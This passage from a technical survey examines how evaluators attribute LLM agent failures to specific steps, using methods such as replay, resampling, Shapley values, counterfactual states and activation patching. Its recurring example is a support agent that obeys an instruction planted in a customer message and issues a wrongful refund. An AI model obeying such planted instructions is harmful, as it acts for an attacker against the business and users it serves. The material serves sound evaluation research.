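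The share depends heavily on the agent and the task. It was 2.3% for a Llama model on the shop tasks and 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on the telephone-support tasks of a newer version of the benchmark. If an evaluator assumes that every failure has one decisive step, the step they identify will often depend on the labelling convention.

### Substituting a corrected action

A replay can show what happens when a step is changed, so the label doesn't have to rest on an expert's guess. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replays to label failed runs automatically. A language model receives the whole run, the error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns everything that follows. The system labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the cause of the failure.

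*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three corrections for each step of a failed run. A step scores 1 if any of the three turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. When a task, such as web browsing, has no program that can be rerun, another model predicts how the run would have ended. CausalFlow found successful repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

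Both methods can take the agent out of its distribution, because the agent doesn't choose the action itself. Suppose a research agent fails to find an article after a sensible search. An analyzer that knows the answer can replace the search with the article's exact title, and the run then succeeds. The agent couldn't have known the title, so its policy would practically never produce that search. By this test, the search caused the failure, although the agent may have searched as well as its information allowed.

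Both methods include instructions meant to prevent this. AgenTracer's analyzer must not reveal the full solution, and CausalFlow's prompt forbids direct use of the correct answer. But when Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer from the repair model, its results fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions. The full method repaired only 21.9% of failures there, so much of its success on these questions probably depended on the answer. On programming tasks, where the model could check its repairs by running the code, results improved slightly without the answer.

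A useless correction can also appear to work by chance, because the agent acts partly at random after the edited step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed runs without any guidance repaired 6.9% of them. At that rate, at least one of three useless corrections would succeed with probability 1 − 0.931³, or about 0.19. If an analyzer tried one useless correction at each of ten steps, at least one would succeed about half the time. AgenTracer's rule labels the earliest step whose correction succeeds as the cause, so chance successes bias its labels towards early steps.

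Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Tracing the Cascade*. They replaced false claims in a biology agent's runs with checked corrections and repaired 65 of 141 failures. Their planner tried different sets of claims until one worked or it ran out of attempts, and each attempt was another chance for the run to succeed by luck. A placebo would show how much luck contributes. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), ReplayRCA uses one by pairing each changed action with a rerun that keeps the original action.

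AgenTracer also makes failures deliberately, by corrupting a step in a successful run and keeping the run if it then fails. The position of the error is known, but the corrupted step may be one the agent would never take. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that such errors can stand out from the surrounding text. They audited other benchmarks with inserted errors, not AgenTracer's data. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier found the inserted error every time, though it was given only one step at a time and not the task. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 58.8% of them.

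On a benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The inserted and natural failures came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a detector trained on inserted errors may learn to recognize unfamiliar text instead of the causes of failure.

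Substitution is still the right test for a mistake the agent always makes, such as misreading every American date, because resampling would never produce the correct reading. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) uses both methods for robots. It restores the simulator to the state before an action, then tries actions from that state, some proposed by a coach and others sampled from the robot's own policy. If the coach's action works and never appears among the policy's samples, the robot probably needs training, and another attempt will rarely help.

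### Redrawing the action from the same policy

Causal Agent Replay applies the idea behind resampled reasoning to whole steps. Shah treats a run as a chain of states, actions and tool results, and defines five interventions on step k. After each intervention, the agent decides every later step again. The last column of the table gives a judgment on whether the agent could have reached the new situation by itself.

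| Intervention | What changes at step k | Could the agent have got there alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model draws its action again | Yes |
| Action | The evaluator chooses the action | Only if the agent sometimes chooses it |
| Observation | The evaluator replaces the tool's result | Only if the tool could have returned it |
| Context | The evaluator edits the history | Often not |
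| Policy | Another model takes over | The new model inherits a history it did not write |

Shah's attribution method is based on resampling because resampling changes only the random draw. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adopts the same five interventions and also relies mainly on resampling. It rejects deleting steps on the grounds that a missing step puts the agent off-distribution.

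The other interventions can also test steps that never vary. For example, if the support agent always obeys the planted instruction, the evaluator can replace the customer's message with one that doesn't contain the instruction. This edit is fairly safe because the agent could easily have received such a message.

To measure a step's effect, Shah keeps all earlier actions as recorded, resamples the step, and runs the agent to the end many times. The effect is the difference between the recorded outcome and the share of new runs that fail, with a confidence interval.

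### Why an irrelevant early step appears to matter

Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it. Suppose the support agent issues the wrong refund in 30% of runs, its decision in the second step alone determines whether the refund is wrong, and the order lookup doesn't influence that decision. The refund was wrong in the recorded run, so the recorded probability of harm is 1.

| Redrawn step | Later steps that also change | Probability of harm afterwards | Measured effect |
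|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Decision and refund | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Decide on the refund | Refund | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Issue the refund | None that matter | 1.00 | 0 |

The lookup scores as high as the decision because redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide. This misleading score is a separate error from the off-distribution artifact, since the agent reaches every situation in the table by itself.

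Shah's answer is the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point where deciding again could still save the run. Here the rule correctly selects the decision.

Under this rule, the step that gets blamed can depend on the number of runs, because a confidence interval shrinks as that number grows. Suppose the agent would still stop itself in 2% of cases just before issuing the refund. With 50 redraws, the evaluator would expect one rescue and probably find no clear effect, and so would blame the decision. With 1,000 redraws, the evaluator would expect about 20 rescues and would blame the refund call instead. Requiring a minimum effect, such as ten percentage points, would prevent this.

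Another solution is to compare neighbouring steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the probability that the agent succeeds when it resumes from each point in the run with its remaining step budget. A step's contribution is the drop in that probability from before the step to after it. For the support agent, the chance of success is 0.70 before the lookup, 0.70 after it, and 0 after the decision, so the lookup contributes nothing and the decision contributes 0.70. *Thought Anchors* compared sentences in much the same way, by resampling the later text with and without the original sentence.

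This comparison needs hardly any extra runs. Redrawing the decision is the same as resuming after the lookup, so Shah has already measured the necessary probabilities. The comparison also separates failures that happen at one step, which the paper calls *cliffs*, from those that build up gradually, which it calls *erosion*. If the agent's initial chance of success was at most one in eight, the paper classifies the task as doomed from the start and doesn't attribute the failure to any step.

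An early step can still matter through its influence on later ones. If the recorded lookup had returned a misleading record that made a wrong decision more likely, cutting the chance of success from 70% to 10%, most of the blame would belong to the lookup. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that a step can therefore have almost no direct effect but a large total effect. To isolate the direct effect, Shah suggests reusing the same random numbers in both versions of the run, but notes that this is hard once their texts differ.

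### Dividing the blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose that in the recorded run, an agent skips an identity check and then approves a payment without looking at the amount, and harm follows only if it does both. When redrawn, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the probability of harm falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves the first mistake in place, so the probability falls to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing the entire run lowers the probability by only 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule doesn't help here because it selects only the second step.

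Comparing neighbouring steps gives the right total but divides it unevenly between the two mistakes. The first mistake raises the probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21, and the second raises it from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. The second mistake gets more than three times the blame only because it came later.

Shah therefore uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount the total changes when that contributor is added, taken over every possible order of adding them one at a time. Here, adding a step means holding it at its recorded action while the agent redraws the rest.

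| Steps held at their recorded actions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. The second step has the same value by symmetry, and the two values sum to 0.91.

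Shah tested the method on a simulated model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, totaling 0.909. In a second simulation, the point-of-commitment rule found the one step that mattered. The number of combinations doubles with every step and passes a million at 20 steps, so for longer runs Shah samples random orders and stops when a fixed budget runs out.

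These tests show that the arithmetic works when the steps are independent. In a real run they rarely are, and the Shapley calculation can then reintroduce the off-policy states that resampling avoided. The third row of the table redraws the first step but keeps the recorded second step. If the support agent's new first step looks up a different order, the evaluator must still force the agent to issue the recorded refund, perhaps for an order it has never looked at. The agent's policy might never do that, in which case the later steps would start from an off-policy state and the average would include their outcomes.

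One remedy would be to estimate how often the agent chooses the recorded action after the redrawn step, and leave out combinations where it almost never does. The result would no longer be a true Shapley value, but it would be based only on things the agent might do. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes Causal Agent Replay for validating its estimates only on two synthetic models. It is still unknown how well the method finds planted causes in real agents.

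### What a replay cannot hold fixed

All these comparisons assume that the evaluator can return the agent to the exact situation it was in. But Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs for identical input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Rounding errors depend on the order of operations, which can change with the number of requests a server handles together. Causal Agent Replay is designed to report how often a replayed model chooses the recorded action, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* notes that Shah's paper gives no figure for this rate. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did reproduce its runs exactly.

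The outside world is harder to restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing online services as limits on replay, because the text of a run doesn't record them. Many Who&When tasks involve searching live websites. If a page has changed since the original run, a replay can succeed because the answer is now easier to find, and the evaluator may attribute the success to the redrawn step. Storing the original pages helps only while the agent requests the same ones, and an effective intervention will often lead it to request different ones.

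Testers can't repeat an action with real consequences, such as issuing a refund, a hundred times to see what happens next. Shah leaves tools that take such actions out of scope and uses simulated ones that return reproducible results. This makes replay practical, but the agent may behave differently if the simulation looks artificial.

An evaluator can also create a situation that no run could produce by repairing only the agent's history or only its environment. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and the evaluator edits the history to remove the deletion. If the file is still missing, the history contradicts the environment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* calls a repaired history paired with a damaged environment "off-support", meaning outside the situations that can occur. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the evaluator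 must restart the run from before the deletion or repair both the history and the files.

### Freezing the context and testing the next decision

Evaluators can avoid many of these difficulties by stopping the replay after one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find failures caused by how an agent's software manages its context, the text the model sees at each step. For example, the software may have cut an important tool result or buried it under old output.

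Li, Xu and colleagues keep the run fixed up to the decision in question and edit only the context the model sees. The model then makes the next decision several times from the original context and several times from the edited one. If restoring a lost result makes the right decision more common, the loss probably contributed to the failure. The researchers chose this approach because full reruns are expensive and may diverge later for reasons unrelated to the edit.

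Since the agent never carries out the new decision, the test needs no copy of the website or database and causes no side effects. It also removes the confound in Shah's method, because it doesn't resample later steps. The model's output is still random, but sampling repeatedly from both contexts accounts for this.

The edited context may still be unfamiliar to the model, but the risk is moderate here because the edit imitates what the agent's software would show after a planned change. An evaluator who rewrote the history freely would not have this safeguard, and the rewrite could contradict tool results elsewhere in the context.

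After one round of changes based on replay and other evidence, the agent's scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose by 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points on three sets of long tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three scores fell by 1.8 points after the first round. The system also compared successful runs with failed ones and used replay only when the comparison left the cause unclear, so the gains are weak evidence of how accurate replay is on its own.

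A frozen-context test measures an edit's effect on a decision but not on the outcome. In the two-mistake example, it could show that a reminder made the agent more likely to check the customer's identity, but not that the check prevents harm only when the agent also overlooks the amount. Agents also often return to an abandoned plan, much as resilient ideas return in written reasoning, and a test that ends after one decision would miss this. Frozen-context tests take less compute than full runs, so an evaluator with a safe simulator can use them to find the decisions that an edit changes, then run only those cases to the end.

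## Building alternatives the agent could have met

An evaluator can test a step without editing it by changing something earlier and letting the agent respond. For example, the support agent can receive a message without the planted instruction, so that it responds as it normally would in a familiar situation. Some evaluators also build tests from real deployment conversations to keep the situations familiar.

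A change of this kind can also test a step that never varies when resampled. When evaluators can't find a suitable cause that they could change, they can try to construct an alternative state that the agent might plausibly have met.

### Changing a cause and running the agent again

In the résumé study in *Thought Branches*, researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same résumé under four names, chosen to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The change is natural because any of the names could appear on a real application. Models hardly ever mention ethnicity or gender in this task, so an evaluator could not have measured the influence of either by deleting sentences about it.

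Sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman than for the White man tended to raise the chance of an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to the kinds of sentence that appeared, and was significant for five of the eight résumés. That share may be too high because the regression involved no resampling, so a sentence that merely states a decision could look like part of its cause.

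The same paper added a hint to a prompt and then removed it, to find out how the hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. The researchers asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often when given the hint. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

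They then moved this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, starting with only the first sentence and adding one sentence at a time until all of it was included. At each length, they had the model continue 100 times. Since the prompt no longer contained the hint, the hint could affect the answer only through the transplanted sentences.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more text was transplanted, with no single sentence accounting for the increase. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

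Some of the rise in the share of hinted answers would occur with any chain chosen for its ending. By the last sentence, the reasoning has practically stated the hinted answer, so the share must climb from its unhinted level to nearly 100%. The evidence for a diffuse influence is therefore that the climb is gradual. Transplanting chains from unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would show whether this gradual climb depends on hints.

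It is also unclear whether the transplanted text is familiar to the unhinted model. *Thought Branches* itself counts a sentence from another context as off-policy unless the model could plausibly have written it in the new one. The model wrote these sentences in a nearly identical context and did not immediately backtrack when continuing from them, but Serval's ledger experiment showed that a model can continue smoothly from a record it would never have produced.

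Small differences can also add up. Suppose each sentence is 0.9 times as likely without the hint as with it. Each sentence would look natural on its own, but a prefix of 50 sentences would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times as likely. Researchers could compute this ratio from the model's token probabilities and report it beside the effect. If the effect were clear in short prefixes, where the ratio is near one, unfamiliarity would be an unlikely explanation.

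### Drawing a game state that never occurred

For agents that play games, researchers have trained neural networks to draw alternative states. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, wanted the smallest change to an Atari screen that would make the agent choose a different action. Their method has four parts:

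1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. Its training penalizes it for keeping information that would reveal the agent's choice of action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
3. A search through a compressed version of the agent's internal activity finds a nearby point at which the agent would prefer the other action.
4. The generator redraws the screen using the action probabilities at that point.

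Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders screens from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated screens was not statistically significant, but nearly a full point is a large gap to dismiss when only 30 people took part.

Olson and colleagues then asked people to identify which of two agents had a fault. The agents scored about equally well, but one could not see its own ship. After watching videos, 57% of 30 people chose correctly. After also seeing generated screens, 90% did, and 60% could name the fault. In the screens generated for the faulty agent, its ship never moved, which revealed the fault.

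A second group of 30 saw real screens instead. For each original screen, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for ones in which the agent had acted differently, and chose the frame where its internal activity was most similar. Correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. These frames were certainly familiar to the agent, but they often differed from the original in many ways, with whole groups of enemies added or missing. Using only states that really occurred can therefore make a comparison harder to interpret.

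A generated state can show something that never occurred in the generator's training data. In Seaquest, for example, a generator once drew two player submarines. A generated screen can also look right to a person but still be unfamiliar to the agent.

An agent's confidence is not a reliable sign that it could have met a generated state. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, showed pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits, and it was often about 99% sure that a shirt was an eight. They recommend *trust scores*, which divide an input's distance from the nearest other class in the training data by its distance from the predicted class. Images that a separate outlier test flagged as unfamiliar had an average score of 0.971, and the rest averaged 1.319. Counterfactual digits from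 a popular generative method averaged 0.977, almost the same as the unfamiliar images. An evaluator could run the same check on generated game states, using the agent's actions as the classes.

### Searching for states the agent can reach

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, avoid drawing states altogether. Their method starts from the state they want to explain and searches through sequences of actions in the real environment until it finds a state where the agent chooses the alternative action. It prefers sequences that do well on three measures, all of which are better when lower:

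- *Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence.
- *Fidelity* is one minus the probability that the agent would choose all those actions.
- *Stochastic uncertainty* is the share of repeated attempts in which the sequence fails to lead to the alternative action, because the environment is partly random.

They illustrate the need for fidelity with the example of an agent that must collect a red or a blue key before opening a door. An explanation might show that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already picked up the red key. If the agent nearly always takes the blue key, this explanation is true but doesn't help much in understanding how the agent behaves.

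Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a generator trained on the agent's recorded states, in two small grid games. In the first game, 76% of the generated states obeyed the rules, and the agent chose the intended action in 58% of them. In the second, all the generated states obeyed the rules, but the agent chose the intended action in 46%. Every state RACCER returned met both conditions, because its search guarantees them. GANterfactual-RL was built for images, so these results may understate its ability.

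In the first game, RACCER found no state in 123 of 500 cases, but in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. The missing answer in those 80 cases is useful to an evaluator, because a generator would have supplied a state anyway.

Reachable states can still be off-policy. RACCER adds its three measures into a single score, so a short and certain path can score best even if the agent would rarely take it. The average fidelity scores of 0.79 and 0.60 correspond to path probabilities of 0.21 and 0.40. Even these probabilities may be too high, because Gajcin and Dusparic calculated them from the agent's reward estimates, whereas trained agents of this type normally take only the action with the highest estimate.

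RACCER also looks forward from the present state, but studying a past failure requires changing what happened before it. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, describe a version called RACCER-Rewind, which goes back several steps, changes the agent's earlier actions and plays forward again. They tested it on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme.

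| Method | Plausible states | Features that differ from the original | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond, after more than half a day of training |
| RACCER | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance (faster forward search) | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

"Plausible" here is a weak requirement, met whenever no station stored or lent more bicycles than its capacity and no shortage reached that capacity.

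### When a plausible alternative changes many things

RACCER-Rewind changed 59% of the features on average, so it is hard to tell which ones altered the agent's decision. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, recommend changing one group of features at a time. Their example is a purple hexagon shown to a classifier that knows only red triangles and blue circles. They first change the colour, which gives a blue hexagon, and then the shape, which gives a blue circle.

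The intermediate blue hexagon is unfamiliar to the classifier. Changing features separately makes each effect easier to identify but can produce combinations that never occur. Changing them together keeps the state plausible but mixes their effects. The better choice depends on whether the evaluator wants to hold everything else fixed or let it vary as it normally would.

The objection is weaker when the evaluator is asking about the effect of a step. If the agent had moved ten bicycles elsewhere an hour earlier, the stocks and shortages at several stations would now be different. Those differences are part of the move's total effect. They are a problem only when the evaluator wants to know which feature of the present state the agent responded to. A generated state is harder to defend this way, because it has no history in which one action caused the other differences.

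### Episodes imagined by a learned model

RACCER needs an environment that it can run repeatedly from a chosen state. When this is impractical, researchers can train a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model can simulate a whole episode by using each predicted state as input for the next prediction.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on logs from three agents learning to park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright and drive around a track (DonkeyCar). It used the models to find starting conditions that would make the agents fail, and measured how closely imagined episodes matched real ones. The table gives the errors in standardized units, and lower is better.

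| Measure | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the agent's actions that the model predicts (R²) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Error after 30 imagined steps | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Error from always predicting the average training run | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between imagined and real episode length | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

For parking, the model's predictions were clearly more accurate than simply using the average run. For the other two tasks, its error was only 8 or 9% lower than the average run's, so after 30 steps it had lost most of what made an individual episode different from a typical one. This loss is serious in a counterfactual test, which compares two versions of the same episode. The low correlation for the humanoid matters less, because 93% of its episodes ran to the time limit.

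These measurements come from situations like those in the training data, and a generator is likely to be least reliable where it has seen little. Xu and colleagues tested how well the model predicted failure in unfamiliar situations, measuring the probability that it ranked a failing start above a successful one. Guessing would give 0.50. The model scored 0.82 on familiar parking tasks and 0.81 when cars started outside the usual range of positions, but only 0.63 when the goal was a parking space that the training data never used as a goal. Sparse data can therefore make predictions much worse in some unfamiliar situations and barely affect them in others, and researchers would only know which by checking.

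DreamTest also uses an imitation of the agent instead of querying the agent itself. The imitation may fail in strange states that the real agent would handle, which would add a second artifact to the one the evaluator is trying to avoid. Xu and colleagues plan to query the real agent in future work.

Because the model makes errors, they use it only to choose what to run, then confirm each result in the simulator. With the best search method for each task, an average of 12 to 22 of every 50 proposed starts led to new failures. This is far more than random testing found, but it also means that a failure predicted by the model is weak evidence until someone has run the real episode.

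### Replaying a run with the same luck

Even when the alternative is familiar to the agent, a rerun differs from the original in its random draws as well as in the change under test. An evaluator who removes the planted instruction and sees no refund can't be sure that the removal would have changed the original run, because the new random draws might have led the agent to decline the refund even with the instruction in place. An intervention shows only what new runs would do after a change, not how the observed run would have gone with that change, which is a *counterfactual* in the strict sense.

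Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, answer the second kind of question by separating the probabilities from the luck. They treat a random choice among options as the following calculation:

1. Take the logarithm of each option's probability, log p.
2. Add an independent random number g to each. It equals −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and it follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
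3. Choose the option with the largest sum.

This procedure selects each option with its probability p. We find the counterfactual by keeping the values of g from the original run, replacing the old probabilities with those that apply after the change, and again choosing the option with the largest sum.

Suppose the support agent can issue a refund, ask for proof or escalate to a person. The planted instruction makes a refund more likely.

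| | Refund | Ask for proof | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the instruction | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Luck in this run (g) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Sum | **−0.29** | −1.10 | −0.61 |
| Probability without the instruction | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Logarithm | −1.61 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| Sum with the same luck | −1.21 | −0.59 | **−0.20** |

The agent issued the refund, but with the same random draws and no planted instruction, it would have escalated. Asking for proof is the most likely action once the instruction is removed, but the draws in this run lead to escalation.

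If nobody recorded the random values g, the evaluator can draw many sets of them and keep those that would have produced the observed action. The exact results for this example are as follows.

| Action in the original run | Refund without the instruction | Ask for proof | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Ask for proof | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Fresh draw, ignoring the original run | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

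An agent that asked for proof even with the instruction present would certainly have done so without it. Oberst and Sontag call this property *counterfactual stability*, meaning that the outcome can switch only to an option whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original choice's. The last row is the average of the first three, weighted by how often each action occurs. The method therefore divides the average effect of a change among individual runs without altering it.

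Keeping the later luck fixed also removes the confound that made the irrelevant order lookup seem as important as the decision to refund. If the lookup has no influence on the decision, redrawing the lookup with the same later luck leaves the decision unchanged, so the lookup correctly scores zero.

### The same luck in generated text

The method also works on the tokens of a language model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue normally, it may go on to thank the user for asking. If the model reuses the original random numbers, it says that purple is the colour of lavender. The method adds little overhead, because the software only has to store the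 state of its random number generator at each token.

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead started with existing text and inferred random draws that could have produced it. They then reused those draws in an altered version of the model and looked for changes in the text that the alteration was not meant to cause. They found many such changes, including in unrelated sentences when the alteration was aimed at gender.

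Holding randomness fixed does not make an edit familiar to the model. If an evaluator inserts a bizarre sentence, the model still has to continue from it. The method works best when the evaluator also changes the cause in a natural way, such as by removing the planted instruction.

Shah noted the difficulty of reusing random numbers once two texts differ. It arises because each set of numbers belongs to a position in the text. If the replacement is three tokens longer than the original, numbers drawn for one word are applied to another. The stability guarantee also may not hold when the software excludes improbable tokens before choosing, as it did in the *Thought Branches* blackmail experiments.

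*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the original token more likely than a fresh draw would. The refund, for example, has a probability of 0.40 under the method and 0.20 in a fresh draw. This is reasonable for an action with a fixed meaning, but the method favours the same word even when a change in context has changed what it means. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses recovered luck to adjust how closely the new text resembles the original. An evaluator should therefore not take close resemblance between two runs as evidence that the changed step was unimportant.

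### Several causal models for the same data

The Gumbel calculation is one way to make a random choice. A program could instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, each as long as one action's probability, then draw a single number and take the action whose stretch contains it. The order of the stretches doesn't affect how often the agent takes each action, but it changes the counterfactual. The table covers runs in which the support agent issued the refund.

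| How the program chooses | Refund without the instruction | Ask for proof | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel calculation | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| One number, in the order refund, ask, escalate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| One number, in the order refund, escalate, ask | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

No experiment that only counts actions can distinguish the three programs. Oberst and Sontag prove the general point with a similar example, and give stability as a reason to prefer the Gumbel version. Stability rules out the program in the second row, which would sometimes switch from asking to escalating even though asking had gained more. But the program in the third row also satisfies stability in this example, so stability doesn't determine a unique answer.

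This objection is easier to answer for language models, because their random choices happen in software. An evaluator who controls that software can use the Gumbel calculation in the original run and record the random values it draws, as Chatzi and colleagues do. The counterfactual then shows how that run would have continued. Evaluators who have only the finished text must assume a mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues justify theirs by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice. For claims about an agent's general behaviour, evaluators can average over many runs, since all three programs give the same averages.

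Nobody can record the randomness behind events in the outside world, and the evaluator must usually learn the probabilities of those events too. Oberst and Sontag show how badly this can go wrong, using 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They removed glucose levels and diabetes status from the patients' records, learned a model of the disease from what remained, and used it to design a new treatment policy. According to the model, 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In the simulator, the new policy was much worse than the old one.

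One patient's counterfactual histories show why. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model predicted a quick discharge, because in its data patients usually went home when treatment stopped and their other vital signs were normal. Keeping the patient's luck fixed did not correct this prediction.

Comparing the counterfactual with the patient's full chart revealed the mistake, and Oberst and Sontag recommend the method for this kind of expert review. To guard against thin data, they also had the model predict death for any treatment that the records never showed in a given state, so the new policy never chose a treatment without precedent. This keeps the model from predicting good outcomes where it has no data, but also prevents it from evaluating untried treatments that might have worked.

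## The same problem inside the network

To produce the next word of a text, a language model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers replace some of them with other values and observe how the output changes, to learn which ones a behaviour depends on. This has the same weakness as editing a step in a run, because the later layers of the network may receive a combination of values that no real input would produce.

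### What to put in place of an activation

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activations in one run of a model with those from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activations, then insert them while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

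Researchers use *ablation* to remove a component's information without substituting any particular alternative, so they have to decide which output counts as carrying no information. Suppose a component outputs 4 for every text about France and 6 for every text about Italy.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Far from anything the later layers normally receive |
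| Mean | 5 | An average of real values that never occurs itself |
| Noise | The real value plus a random number | Usually a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | 4 or 6, taken from another text | A real value that may contradict the other activations |

Zero is often not a neutral replacement value. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, Nadaf (2026) describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that minimizes the model's average error. Zero and the mean are also constants, so the best constant can't do more damage than either, which removes the part of the damage that comes from a badly chosen constant. The best constant may still be a value, like 5, that never occurs in the network.

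Resampling avoids such values. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* used it to test complete explanations. The method treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations researchers can resample without affecting behaviour. If the component above passes on only the country, swapping its values among texts about France should not change the network's behaviour. If it does, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research applied the test to how a small language model handles induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) and to a model that checks sequences of brackets.

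Resampling activations is more likely to cause off-distribution artifacts than resampling reasoning, because a resampled activation comes from a different input and may not fit with the activations from the current one. When a model resamples a sentence of reasoning, it generates the new sentence from the current context.

### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with simple geometry how this goes wrong. Suppose a layer has two activations, and all natural inputs of one class fall within a circle of radius r. One input lies at u = (u₁, u₂) from the centre and another at v = (v₁, v₂). A patch that takes the first activation from u and keeps the other from v produces the point (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the circle whenever

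u₁² + v₂² > r²

If r = 1, u = (0.9, 0.1) and v = (0.1, 0.9), both points are about 0.91 from the centre, so both are natural. The patched point, (0.9, 0.9), is about 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, although each of its values came from a real input of the same class. Patching in the opposite direction gives (0.1, 0.1), which is well inside the circle.

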